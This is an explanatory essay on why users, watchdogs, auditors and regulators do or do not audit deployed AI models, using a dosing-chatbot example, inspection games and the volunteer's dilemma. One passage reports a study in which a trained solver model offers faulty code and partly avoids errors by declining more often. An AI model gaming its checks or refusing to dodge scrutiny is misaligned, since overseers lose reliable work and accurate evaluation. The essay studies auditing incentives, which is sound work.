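# Why users and outsiders do or do not audit deployed AI models

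## What is an audit of a deployed AI model, and who can carry one out?

An audit of an AI model is a deliberate test of how the model behaves in general, whose result could be useful to people other than the tester. Developers test their models before release. Once a model is deployed, meaning that people outside the developer are using it directly or through a product, anyone with an account can test it too, and so can journalists, academics, campaign groups, professional auditors and public authorities. There are many possible testers. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report. Whether any of them has reason to test a model depends on who pays for the test and who benefits from it, and those are often different people.

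In an invented example, a chatbot that answers questions about medicines may have a flaw that makes it give wrong doses. A user can audit it by spending an evening asking it questions and comparing the answers with a printed dosing guide, which costs her $20, mostly in time. If the model is flawed and she relies on it anyway, she loses $1,000 on average. That average counts doctor's bills and days off work, and includes the many occasions when a wrong dose does no harm. A serious injury would cost far more. Here c is the cost of one audit ($20), L is one user's loss from a flawed model ($1,000), q is the chance that the model is flawed, and N is the number of users.

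### Checks, audits and reports

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a fever medicine to give her small child, then compares the reply with the leaflet in the box. She has checked one answer. This takes a minute and resolves her immediate question, but she learns very little about what the chatbot will tell another parent about another drug. She would be auditing the chatbot if she wrote fifty questions that varied the drug and the patient's age and weight, looked up the right answers beforehand, and counted how often the chatbot got them wrong.

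Reporting the results is a further step that takes more work. While the tally stays in her notebook, it protects only her and the people she tells. To reach strangers, she has to write it up, keep the evidence, find somewhere to publish it and perhaps argue with the developer. People can also report a problem without doing an audit. A screenshot of one alarming dose may spread widely and may be a valuable tip, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot makes the mistake.

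Researchers disagree about how much the word "audit" should cover. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of what AI can learn from audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, describes an audit as a comparison of a system's performance with what people expect of it. By convention, a company auditing its own products conducts a first-party audit, a customer under contract (or someone the customer hires) conducts a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose conducts a third-party audit. The convention leaves out work by journalists, academics and non-profits, as Raji and colleagues note, although such work has exposed many of the best-known failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work with deep, secure access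 to a developer's non-public information, which rules out every ordinary user and nearly every reporter.

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses a much broader definition, counting as an audit anything people do, formally or informally, to investigate whether a system operates in a socially harmful way. This definition works better for a question about motives, because a parent who asks a model fifty questions and a firm contracted to test it both have to decide whether a test is worth the effort and expense. However, two audits under this definition can differ greatly in how much confidence they justify.

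Much auditing needs no help from the developer. Shen and colleagues reproduce a list of five audit methods by Sandvig and co-workers. One is the code audit, which means reading the system's source code and normally requires the owner's permission. The other four are surveying users about their experiences, sending the system large numbers of automated queries, creating fake accounts to see whether it treats different people differently, and hiring a crowd to test it. An outsider can attempt any of these four with black-box access, which is the ability to send inputs and read outputs without seeing the model's internals, or with the cooperation of people who have that access.

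### Who sees what, and who pays

Six parties matter most, and they stand in very different positions.

| Party | What it can see | What it pays to test | What it gains from a finding | Does it bear the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model internals, user traffic, its own test results | Staff time, computing, possibly a later release | A chance to repair the flaw early; publicity may cost it sales | Indirectly, through lost customers, lawsuits or fines |
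| Individual user | Answers to her own questions, public scores, news | An evening, or $20 in the example | She avoids her own loss | Yes, $1,000 on average in the example |
| Business user | Answers inside its own product, its customers' complaints | Staff or consultants | It avoids losses and liability across all its customers | In part; its customers bear the rest |
| Watchdog (an outsider with no contract with the developer) | Inputs, outputs and public documents | Staff time and access fees, plus the risk of a lost account or a lawsuit | A story, a publication or progress for a cause | Rarely, though it may represent people who do |
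| Commissioned auditor (an outside auditor who depends on the developer for pay, access or both) | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes internals | Labour, often at the developer's expense | A fee and a reputation; an unwelcome finding may cost it the next contract | No |
| Regulator | Public scores, audits and incident reports, plus whatever the law lets it demand | Public money and scarce expert staff | Grounds for enforcement | No; the public does |

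The column on what each party can see draws heavily on *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which maps the parties to build a computer simulation of the market. The entries on costs and gains are mostly inferred from each party's position, and nobody has measured them comprehensively.

The people who bear most of the harm from a model's errors are the least able to see those errors. Dave and colleagues describe a model's capabilities as a credence good, economists' term for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge directly, often not even after using it. Medical treatment is a familiar example. A patient who takes slightly too much of a drug on a chatbot's advice and feels unwell may well blame the illness. Even if she loses $1,000 as a result, she may not learn that the chatbot was at fault.

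Developers have a great deal of information but mixed motives. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method OpenAI uses to estimate, from a uniform sample of real traffic, how often a new model will misbehave. For six of nine categories of disallowed content, it gave better estimates than a set of deliberately difficult prompts. An outsider could copy the method but would not have the traffic data. The company that has the data, however, is also competing for market position, and Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

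Watchdogs can face retaliation from companies as well as expense. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article on Deb Raji's proposals for outside auditors, reports that some companies have responded to scrutiny with civil suits or with criminal charges under anti-hacking laws. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) still lists lost access and legal threats among the risks of probing models.

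Commissioned auditors can get more access, but the developer sets the terms. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes this promise but objects that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies. How much pay and access bias what these auditors report is a large, separate question.

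Public bodies have authority, but they can miss problems for years. The US standards institute NIST regularly tested commercial face-recognition software but did not measure how its accuracy varied between demographic groups until 2019. Raji and colleagues credit an outside audit, Gender Shades, with prompting the change. NIST then found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. This is one case about face recognition, and NIST has no enforcement powers, but regulators can miss problems too, since Raji and colleagues judge that they lack the capacity to run audits themselves.

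Being allowed to take part in an audit is also different from being able to run one. In a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself. They argue that an independent evaluator needs freedom of judgement, the practical means to run and repeat tests, and enough institutional continuity. Our user with her dosing guide has full freedom of judgement, but very little practical means or institutional continuity.

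The six roles overlap. A nurse who uses the chatbot at work and publishes her tests is both a user and a watchdog. In *User-based algorithmic auditing*, Hacohen (2025) proposes that regulators make use of this overlap by having users lead audits or assist outside auditors.

### Why a published finding is a public good

In economics, a public good, such as street lighting, benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A published audit fits this description well. If the user posts her finding that the chatbot gets children's doses wrong, a thousand parents can read it as easily as one, and she has no practical way to charge them. If the developer then fixes the model, even people who never heard of her benefit.

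A private check has neither property. The parent who compares an answer with a drug's leaflet protects one child, and a parent whose child takes a different drug has to do a new check. An unpublished audit is an intermediate case, because it contains information that would help others but only once somebody releases it. An auditor can also sell results only to subscribers, which excludes everyone else, at least until the results leak or the developer fixes the flaw.

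A test can benefit users as a group far more than it benefits the person who runs it. Suppose that 10,000 people rely on the chatbot and that it is flawed. Together they stand to lose N × L, or $10 million. One evening of testing at $20 could prevent that entire loss, provided that the test catches the flaw, the report reaches everyone and they act on it. The tester's own share of the saving is only $1,000, and she will normally consider only that share when deciding whether to spend the evening.

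This leads to free-riding, which means leaving a costly task to others while sharing in its benefit. It doesn't require bad character. Each of the 10,000 users would be glad of a published audit and can expect to benefit from it without paying, so each has some reason to wait for somebody else to act. Businesses are in the same position. Brundage and colleagues list cheaper due diligence among the main advantages of shared audits, because companies and government agencies can rely on them instead of evaluating models themselves. But being able to rely on a shared audit once it exists also weakens each company's reason to pay for it in the first place.

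The usual remedy for an undersupplied public good is collective funding, and writers on AI have proposed it repeatedly. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observed that third-party auditing imposes costs but that its insights could benefit people even in countries with different rules, and it recommended a task force on how to conduct and fund such auditing. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls for public funding of the tests themselves, on a par with other scientific measurement infrastructure. This funding would have to be continuous because developers keep changing the models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

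### Visible and hidden flaws

How much users can scrutinise a model depends heavily on the kind of flaw. Here, a flaw is visible if someone able to recognise it could notice it in ordinary use, and hidden if only deliberate or repeated testing reveals it.

Users have been good at finding visible flaws, at least in systems older than today's chatbots. Shen and colleagues recount how users came to suspect Twitter's automatic image cropping of racial bias. A white researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's preview showed only the researcher. Other users then tried more pictures and built on one another's results. Twitter had tested the feature for bias before launch. In another case, a product team spent months removing gender and racial biases from an image-captioning system, released it, and then learned from users that it was labelling mosques and synagogues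 as "churches", a mistake that anyone who recognised the buildings could notice without looking for it.

In the dosing example, the difficulty is recognizing the flaw. If the chatbot recommends ten times the normal dose, a nurse will notice at once, but many parents reading the same answer will not.

Some flaws stay hidden because they are rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of questions while deployed models handle billions a day, so a failure that never occurs in testing may still occur in use. If each answer independently has a chance p of being dangerous, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer in n questions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 100,000, a user who asks 100 questions has about one chance in a thousand of seeing the flaw, and she would need to ask roughly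 300,000 to have a 95 percent chance. In a billion answers, the chatbot would give about 10,000 dangerous ones. Each recipient would see a single odd reply, and only the developer could see them all together.

Other flaws stay hidden because no single answer looks wrong. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) considers a company that hosts a model and profits from every token, the fragment of text by which providers bill. The company has a motive to tune the model to give needlessly long replies while keeping it hard to distinguish from the one it advertises. However many replies a watchdog reads, it needs a statistical comparison with the advertised model to show that the two models differ.

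Skilled outsiders can find rare behaviour more efficiently than by asking random questions. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated random prompts, kept those that drew the most extreme replies, searched for similar prompts, and repeated the process. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in a thousand, without the thousands of questions that random sampling would need to measure it well. With only black-box access, and in some cases as few as 200 evaluations, they provoked runaway replies from ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their probabilities apply to artificial prompts and do not estimate how often real users meet the problem. The method also needs a score for every reply.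 A computer can easily measure the length of an answer, but scoring a drug dose requires a reliable source for the correct dose.

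## When is it worth one user's while to check?

A user who relies on an untested chatbot has an expected loss of qL, where q is the chance of a flaw and L is the loss it would cause her. If she counts only her own costs and expects nobody else to test the chatbot, she should audit it when qL is greater than c, the cost of the audit. In the dosing example, c is $20 and L is $1,000, so the break-even chance of a flaw is 2 percent. If she thinks the chance is 5 percent, her expected loss is $50, which is more than the audit costs.

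This rule assumes that the audit always finds the flaw. If her fifty questions would catch it only half the time, the audit saves her half as much on average, and the break-even point rises to 4 percent. If the flaw shows up so rarely that the audit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it, the audit would save her only $1 on average even if she were certain that the flaw existed. That is less than the $20 her evening is worth.

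A test is also worthless to her if no result could change what she does. If a sound chatbot would be worth $100 to her, she does better to avoid the chatbot than to use it untested once q, the chance of a flaw, passes about 9 percent. An audit may still be worthwhile, because it could show that the chatbot is sound and let her use it, but only while (1 − q) × $100 exceeds the audit's $20 cost, or q is below 80 percent. Users who are already nearly sure that a chatbot is sound, or that it is flawed, have little reason to audit it.

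### When the developer can respond

So far q has been fixed, but a developer can make flaws less likely by spending more on testing and repairs, and how much it spends may depend on whether it expects an audit. Economists study this as an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection. Let g be what the developer gains by releasing a flawed model, mainly the money it saves, and let F be the penalty it pays if an audit finds the flaw. Suppose g is $3,000 and F is $10,000.

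| | User audits | User does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases a flawed model | Developer gets g − F; user loses c | Developer gets g; user loses L |
| Developer releases a sound model | Developer gets 0; user loses c | Both get 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer always releases sound models, the user is wasting her $20 and will stop auditing. Once she stops, the developer can gain $3,000 by skipping the repairs. If it always skips them, she will audit every time, and the developer will lose $7,000 on each flawed release and go back to doing the repairs. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) compare the game to a penalty kick in football, where a kicker who always shoots left makes the goalkeeper's job easy. The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random, with probabilities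 that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing.

If the user audits with probability a, a flawed release earns the developer g − aF on average and a sound one earns it nothing extra, so the developer is indifferent when a = g/F, or 30 percent. The user loses qL on average if she does not audit and c if she does, so she is indifferent when q = c/L, or 2 percent. This was her break-even point when q was fixed, and it is now also the rate at which the developer releases flawed models.

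Oddly, each side's behaviour here depends entirely on the other side's payoffs. Suppose a government doubles the penalty to $20,000. If the user kept auditing 30 percent of the time, a flawed release would now lose the developer $3,000 on average, so it would stop releasing flawed models. She would then have no reason to audit. Their behaviour settles again only when she audits 15 percent of the time and the flaw rate is back at 2 percent, because neither c nor L has changed. The higher penalty has halved auditing without reducing flaws. It has not helped the user either, since she still expects to lose $20 whether she audits or not. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, call this by its usual name, the "paradox of penalties", and trace it to work by the political scientist George Tsebelis.

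By the same reasoning, a cheaper audit reduces flaws without producing more audits. If the cost fell from $20 to $5, the flaw rate would fall to 0.5 percent and the user would still audit 30 percent of the time. (How far better tools could cut that cost is a separate matter.)

This result depends on several assumptions. The penalty must exceed the developer's gain, or the developer will release flawed models whatever the user does. The user's loss from a flaw must exceed the cost of an audit, or she will never audit. Each side must know the other's payoffs, although few users could guess what a developer saves by skipping a test. The flaw must also be under the developer's control. If 5 percent of chatbots came out flawed despite their developers' best efforts, q could never fall to 2 percent, and the user would do best to audit every time, however large the penalty.

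Another simplification in the game is that an audit that finds a flaw automatically triggers the penalty. In practice, the user would have to report the flaw, and reporting it brings her no further benefit because she has already protected herself by not relying on the chatbot.

In principle, the user could escape the paradox by committing in advance to audit 31 percent of the time, whatever she believed about the developer. The developer would then never gain by releasing flawed models. But she would be spending money to test models she knew were sound, and nothing holds her to the promise. Agarwal and colleagues point to economic research in which a separately rewarded supervisor restores this kind of commitment, at the risk that the supervisor colludes with the party being supervised.

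### What happened in laboratory inspection games

People in experiments behave only partly as the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker ran an inspection game with 196 people at the University of Leipzig, who first earned money in a quiz. Each group of four had two people who could steal from each other and two inspectors, each of whom could inspect one of them. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector gave up 5 points to inspect and received 10 if the inspection exposed a theft. Everyone played 30 rounds in newly shuffled groups, 15 with a punishment of 6 points for a detected theft and 15 with a punishment of 25. One of the two experiments started with the low punishment, the other with the high one.

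With these payoffs, theory predicts that people will steal half the time at either level of punishment, and that the higher punishment will cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent. Each observed range below covers the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

| | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed (experiments 1 and 2) | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed (experiments 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
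| Low punishment | 50% | 54–66%; 64–72% | 83% | 48–56%; 54–64% |
| High punishment | 50% | 33–46%; 44–52% | 20% | 31–40%; 42–56% |

The inspectors cut back when punishment rose, as the paradox requires, but by much less than predicted. Theft also fell, which the theory rules out. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they are imperfect strategists who respond to their own payoffs as well as to their opponents'. In their computer simulations, agents whose decisions were about half calculation and half chance matched the data best.

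*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports the same pattern and adds that people learned only slowly in these games. It also has 196 subjects and probably describes the same experiments, so it should not count as a second confirmation. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) reports a new experiment with 200 new subjects, which varied the inspectors' incentives instead of the punishment. Theory predicts that stronger incentives to inspect will reduce theft without changing the rate of inspection. Theft did fall, but inspections also rose.

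If AI users and developers behave like these subjects, larger penalties would somewhat reduce both flaws and auditing, while cheaper audits would reduce flaws and increase auditing. This is more encouraging than the pure theory, but the laboratory differs from the chatbot market in two important ways. Inspectors learned after each round what the other player had done, even if they had not paid to inspect, whereas a parent who skips the audit may never find out whether the doses were wrong. Developers also have staff and data to help them estimate their chances of being caught, so they may behave more like the calculating player in the theory than the Leipzig volunteers did.

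Agarwal and colleagues cite these experiments in applying the inspection game to AI, but the auditor in their work is itself a language model in training. A second model, the solver, writes code or declines to, and the auditor can write a test meant to make faulty code fail. Their version of the game adds a loss for false alarms. If f is the extra loss from auditing something that turns out to be sound, the equilibrium flaw rate becomes (c + f)/(L + f). For the user with the dosing guide, an f of $50, perhaps for the trouble of wrongly accusing a developer, would raise that rate from 2 percent to 6.7 percent.

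Agarwal and colleagues then trained the pair under different reward schemes. The share of tasks on which the solver offered faulty code fell from 62 percent to 29 percent under a scheme that kept adjusting the rewards as the models learned, but ended at about 60 percent under two fixed schemes. They made only one training run per scheme, and on a separate set of coding tasks the improved solver avoided errors partly by declining more often. A laboratory can adjust rewards this way for a model in training, but not for ordinary users, whose rewards nobody sets.

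### Trust as a decision to check less

Most people use a chatbot repeatedly, and what they saw last week affects whether they check today. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as monitoring someone's actions less often after seeing enough good behaviour. By this definition, people can use a chatbot without trusting it, as a nurse does if she consults it daily but looks up every dose it gives her.

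Perret and colleagues study games in which both players face the same choices, such as two traders who can each be honest or cheat. They find that trust in this sense helps cooperation most when cheating is tempting and monitoring takes a lot of effort, because it spares players from constant checking. It also helps when players make occasional mistakes, since a partner who is not looking does not retaliate, which may preserve a valuable relationship. This second benefit applies poorly to a chatbot that gives medical advice, because a parent who overlooks a wrong dose gives it to her child.

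*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to the unequal relationship between a user and an AI developer. One user interacts with one developer for r rounds, and the developer's product is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. The user gets a benefit of b per round from a safe product and μ × b from an unsafe one, where μ is at most 1 and is negative if the product does her net harm. She can check the product, for example by verifying an answer or looking up how regulators have audited the system, and each check subtracts ε from her total benefit.

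The user follows one of five strategies. In the table, θ is the number of consecutive good or bad results after which she relaxes, and p is the chance that she checks in any later round. The payoffs are averages per round. The numbers in brackets assume b = 1, μ = −1, r = 10, ε = 0.05, θ = 3 and p = 0.25. With these values, a check lowers her payoff by a twentieth of the benefit of a safe product, and an unsafe product harms her as much as a safe one benefits her.

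| Strategy | What the user does | Payoff with a safe developer | Payoff with an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt (AllA) | Uses the product and never checks | b (1.00) | μb (−1.00) |
| Never adopt (AllN) | Stays away | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | Starts by using it, checks every round, and stops using it after a bad result | b − ε (0.95) | μb/r − ε (−0.15) |
| Trusting (TUA) | Plays tit-for-tat until θ good results in a row, then checks only occasionally | b − ε[θ + (r − θ)p]/r (0.98) | μb/r − ε (−0.15) |
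| Distrusting (DtG) | Plays tit-for-tat until θ bad results in a row, then stays away and checks only occasionally | b − ε (0.95) | μb/r − ε[θ + (r − θ)p]/r (−0.12) |

### When constant checking pays

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on α, the share of developers who are safe. With a safe developer, the constant checker earns ε less per round than the user who never checks. With an unsafe one, she also pays ε but suffers the harm only in the first round, so she avoids a loss of |μ|b in r − 1 of the r rounds. Constant checking therefore beats never checking when

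ε < (1 − α) × |μ| × b × (1 − 1/r).

This is the rule qL > c in another form. The share of unsafe developers, 1 − α, replaces q, the cost ε replaces c, and the rest is the avoidable loss, L. The loss includes the factor 1 − 1/r because even a vigilant user suffers once before she can react. With the numbers in the table, the right-hand side is 0.9 × (1 − α), so checking is worthwhile only if more than about 5.6 percent of developers are unsafe. If she expected to use the product only twice, the threshold would be 10 percent, because she would have less future use to protect.

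As in the one-off decision, checking also stops being worthwhile when too many developers are unsafe. If more than about 86 percent are unsafe, a user does better by staying away altogether than by checking constantly.

The trusting strategy lowers the threshold. Against a safe developer, a user who relaxes after three good results makes fewer than half as many checks, and her strategy beats never checking if more than about 2.7 percent of developers are unsafe. The table leaves out a strategy with even fewer checks, which is to check only in the first round. That is enough to learn whether a developer is safe, because developers in this model never change from safe to unsafe. Checking once would beat never checking if just 0.6 percent of developers were unsafe. Repeated checking makes more sense in reality than in the model, because real developers keep changing their products.

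### The three long-run outcomes

The calculation so far has taken α as given. Bashir and colleagues let it change by assuming that users and developers copy the strategies that earn more in their own group. A safe developer bears an extra cost, corresponding to g in the inspection game, and an unsafe one faces an institutional punishment v. Unlike F, v applies in every round in which someone uses the unsafe product, whether or not that person checks. A user's check hurts the developer only because she stops using the product.

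Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can last, each under its own conditions.

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Developers are unsafe and nobody uses their products | Unsafe products do users net harm (μ is negative) |
| Developers are unsafe and everybody uses their products | Unsafe products still give users a net benefit (μ is positive), and the punishment is smaller than the cost of safety |
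| Developers are safe and everybody uses their products | The punishment is larger than the cost of safety |

In this model, widespread use of unsafe AI lasts only if users still gain from the product on balance, because users it harmed would eventually leave. That makes this outcome less alarming than it sounds, but the payoffs exclude harm to anyone other than the user. The model also assumes that she notices how well she is doing, and she may not, as the example of the patient who blames her illness for a chatbot's mistake suggests.

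In the one good outcome, every user always adopts without checking, and punishment alone keeps developers acting safely. Bashir and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this outcome also requires users who can afford to check at least occasionally. They base this second condition mainly on their simulations, in which the cost of checking affects where a population ends up.

In the main simulations, a developer earns 4 per round from a user. Safety measures reduce that by 0.5, and the punishment for being unsafe reduces it by 0.1. Against users who never check, an unsafe developer therefore earns more than a safe one, 3.9 per round compared with 3.5. Against users who always check, the unsafe developer loses its customers after the first of ten rounds and averages 0.39 per round. If every user either always checks or never checks, safety is the better policy for the developer when more than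 about 11 percent of users check. Those few checkers protect everyone else, so each of them has a reason to stop checking, and this becomes the main difficulty in larger groups of users.

When checks cost little, developers in the simulations soon became entirely safe, even though the punishment was weaker than the cost of safety. At a cost of 0.5 per check, an eighth of the user's benefit from a safe product, behavior cycled. Users saw safe products and stopped checking, developers began to make unsafe ones, and users started checking again. At a cost of 1, users gave up checking, developers made unsafe products, and users then abandoned the products. The formula helps to explain the collapse. An unsafe product in these simulations caused 0.8 of harm per round, and constant checking could avoid 0.72 of that on average, so checking at a cost of 1 per round was not worthwhile even if every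 developer was unsafe.

The success of low-effort checking may not last. Bashir and colleagues prove that a population of safe developers and distrusting users, which became common in those runs, is not stable. When developers are safe, a user who never checks always does slightly better than one who does. If a check takes very little effort, this advantage is tiny, so users may drift away from checking only slowly.

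The checking cost at which safety breaks down also depends on how users and developers learn. In a second set of simulations, they learned by trial and error instead of copying others. Safety survived at a cost of 1, weakened at 1.5 and collapsed at 2. When the learners experimented more often with other strategies, 56 percent of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. Higher checking costs undermined safety across the methods, but none of these thresholds is an estimate for any real product.

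Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all users as equally able to check and leave out incidents that only some people see. Their model is also limited because it pairs one user with one developer. A user who finds an unsafe product stops using it but warns nobody. The model therefore describes private checks, and we can learn very little from it about published audits.

### Users who differ in what they can find out

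The cost of an audit varies widely from person to person. A nurse who knows the usual doses by heart might audit the chatbot for $5 worth of her time, which would be worthwhile even at a flaw rate of 0.5 percent. A parent who had to pay a pharmacist $100 to judge the answers would need a flaw rate of 10 percent for the audit to be worthwhile.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Auditing Differentially Private Algorithms with Epistemically Disparate Herd* (Yang, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) builds a model around such differences. It uses the term "herd audit" for an audit by a varied population of end users. In the model, a developer promises differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person's data. Keeping the promise means adding random noise, which makes the algorithm less accurate, so the developer is tempted to add less noise than the promise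 requires.

The user in this model does not simply choose between auditing and not auditing. She decides how much evidence to gather and then declares the algorithm compliant or non-compliant. She chooses so as to maximise

E[u] − λ × I.

Here E[u] is her expected payoff from the verdict, which is lower if she gets it wrong, and I is how much the evidence reduces her uncertainty. The epistemic factor, λ, is the effort each unit of that reduction takes her. It is low for an expert with good access to information and high for someone who lacks both expertise and access.

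A user's confidence in her verdict depends strongly on λ. Suppose she starts out thinking compliance and non-compliance equally likely, and that a wrong verdict of either kind means a loss of 1. If she gathers the best amount of evidence, her confidence in her verdict is 1/(1 + e^(−1/λ)). This is 98 percent when λ is 0.25, 73 percent when λ is 1, and 56 percent when λ is 4, barely above the 50 percent she started with. Stopping at 56 percent is rational rather than lazy, because gathering better evidence would burden her more than the mistakes it would prevent.

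Developers can exploit a user's lack of information. If λ is infinite, the user learns nothing, so her verdict does not depend on what the developer has done, and a dishonest developer breaks its promise as much as it can. Yang and colleagues conclude that herd audits work when users can get information easily, that is, when λ is small. But their analysis is inconsistent. In one remark they say that a dishonest developer is more likely to break its promise when λ is small, while in their introduction and conclusion they say the opposite. The case of infinite λ fits the conclusion better than the remark, but it does not show that every reduction in λ improves developers' behaviour.

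The larger gap, for the question of motives, is that the model starts with a user who is already an auditor and must give a verdict, suffering if it is wrong, whereas a real user can decline to give one. Yang and colleagues leave users' incentives to take part, and the design of a scheme to encourage them, for future work. The model therefore helps explain why c is higher for some users than for others, but not why any of them would choose to audit. The game is also between one user and one developer, although its name suggests a crowd.

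### How often people check

None of these models uses a measured rate of checking. Bashir and colleagues assumed that trusting users cut their checking to a quarter of the time after three good results, but they chose those figures to illustrate the model. Researchers could apply Perret and colleagues' definition to real people, since it requires only a record of who checks and when, but the paper's own results come from calculations.

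The definition needs care to apply, because someone who tells a survey that they "usually" verify a chatbot's answers may only mean that they reread them quickly. Records of behaviour, such as whether a user opened a cited source or ran the code before using it, are harder to misread. They can still mislead when a person supervises an AI agent, because a click on "approve" does not show that she read what she was approving. Both surveys and records would also mostly capture checks of single answers, not audits.

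The models make different predictions that such records could test. Under the simple rule that qL must exceed c, users should check less as c rises and as the product becomes more reliable. A user with the trusting strategy should check less as she gains experience, even if the product is no more reliable, and the drop should come soon after a run of good results. In the equilibrium of the inspection game, c should make no difference to how often she checks, since only the developer's gain and penalty matter. In Rauhut's second experiment, however, inspectors with stronger incentives inspected more, which counts against this last prediction.

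Inspectors in Rauhut and Junker's laboratory experiment typically checked between a third and two-thirds of cases. They earned cash for every theft they exposed, knew the fixed cost of each inspection, and had no other task, so we can't use their rates to estimate how often a parent with a sick child would check a chatbot's answer.

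## Does a larger user base bring more scrutiny or less?

One user who publishes an audit protects everyone who relies on the same chatbot, so each user's decision depends on what she expects the others to do. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, compare this kind of choice to driving past debris on a busy road. One call to the authorities is enough, so a driver who assumes that somebody has already called doesn't bother. If every driver assumes this, the debris stays. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled the problem as a game in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma.

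### How often nobody tests

Suppose that N users of the dosing chatbot each decide whether to spend $20 on an audit, all at the same moment and without consulting one another. The chance of a flaw, q, is fixed at 20 percent, so relying on an untested chatbot costs each user qL, or $200, on average. An audit always finds any flaw, publishing the result costs nothing, and everyone reads the result and acts on it.

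A user who audits loses $20 for certain. A user who doesn't audit loses $200 on average if nobody else does either, and nothing if somebody else does. Because the users are identical, the natural equilibrium is one in which each of them audits with the same probability, p. The other N − 1 users all stay idle with probability (1 − p)^(N−1), so a user is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when

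c = qL × (1 − p)^(N−1).

Solving for p gives 1 − (c/qL)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that nobody at all tests is (1 − p)^N, which equals (c/qL)^(N/(N−1)).

| Number of users | Chance that a given user tests | Expected number of testers | Chance that nobody tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.26 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.30 | 9.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.023% | 2.30 | 10.0% |

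A larger user base can have slightly more testers on average and still be more likely to have none. If two users each have an independent 90% chance of testing a model, the average is 1.8 testers and the chance of none is 1%. If 10,000 users each test very rarely, the number of testers varies more by chance, so an average of 2.3 still leaves a 10% chance of none.

Each user's expected loss is $20 regardless of the number of users, because in equilibrium she does equally well whether or not she audits, and auditing costs $20. If 10,000 users could split the cost of one audit, each would pay a fifth of a cent. The number of users changes where the losses come from. Two users lose $40 in total, of which $36 is spent on testing. Ten thousand users lose $200,000, of which only about $46 is spent on testing, and the rest is harm from flawed chatbots that nobody tested.

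In a large group, the chance that nobody tests is close to c/qL, so it depends much more on the stakes than on the number of users. If a flaw cost each user $100,000 instead of $1,000, the chance that nobody tests would be 0.1 percent. If the loss stayed at $1,000 but users thought the chance of a flaw was only 3 percent, the chance that nobody tests would be two in three. If they thought a flaw was less than 2 percent likely, nobody would test. Popularity may therefore reduce testing in a second way, if people assume a widely used product is sound.

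The game also has N equilibria in which exactly one person volunteers and everyone else relies on her, as Kopányi-Peuker (2018) points out in *Yes, I'll do it*. These are much better for the group, since somebody always acts and nobody duplicates the work, but strangers have no obvious way to agree on who should volunteer.

Real users can also wait to see whether somebody else publishes first. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for any member to pay for a benefit to all three. Someone paid in about 84 percent of the groups, but in roughly two-thirds of those, only in the last moments. The players lost nothing by waiting, whereas parents keep using the chatbot while they wait.

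### When the developer expects a crowd

The analysis so far has left out the developer's choices. In the inspection game with one user, the developer released flawed models at a rate of c/L, or 2 percent, because that rate made the user indifferent between auditing and not auditing. The formula below extends this to many users by combining the inspection game with the volunteer's dilemma. It is a new calculation for this example, not a published result.

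The developer gains g from a flawed release and pays the penalty F if at least one user audits. It is indifferent when the chance of at least one audit is g/F, which means that nobody audits with probability 1 − g/F. The chance that all the *other* users stay idle is then (1 − g/F)^((N−1)/N). Putting this into the users' own condition gives

q = (c/L) × (1 − g/F)^(−(N−1)/N).

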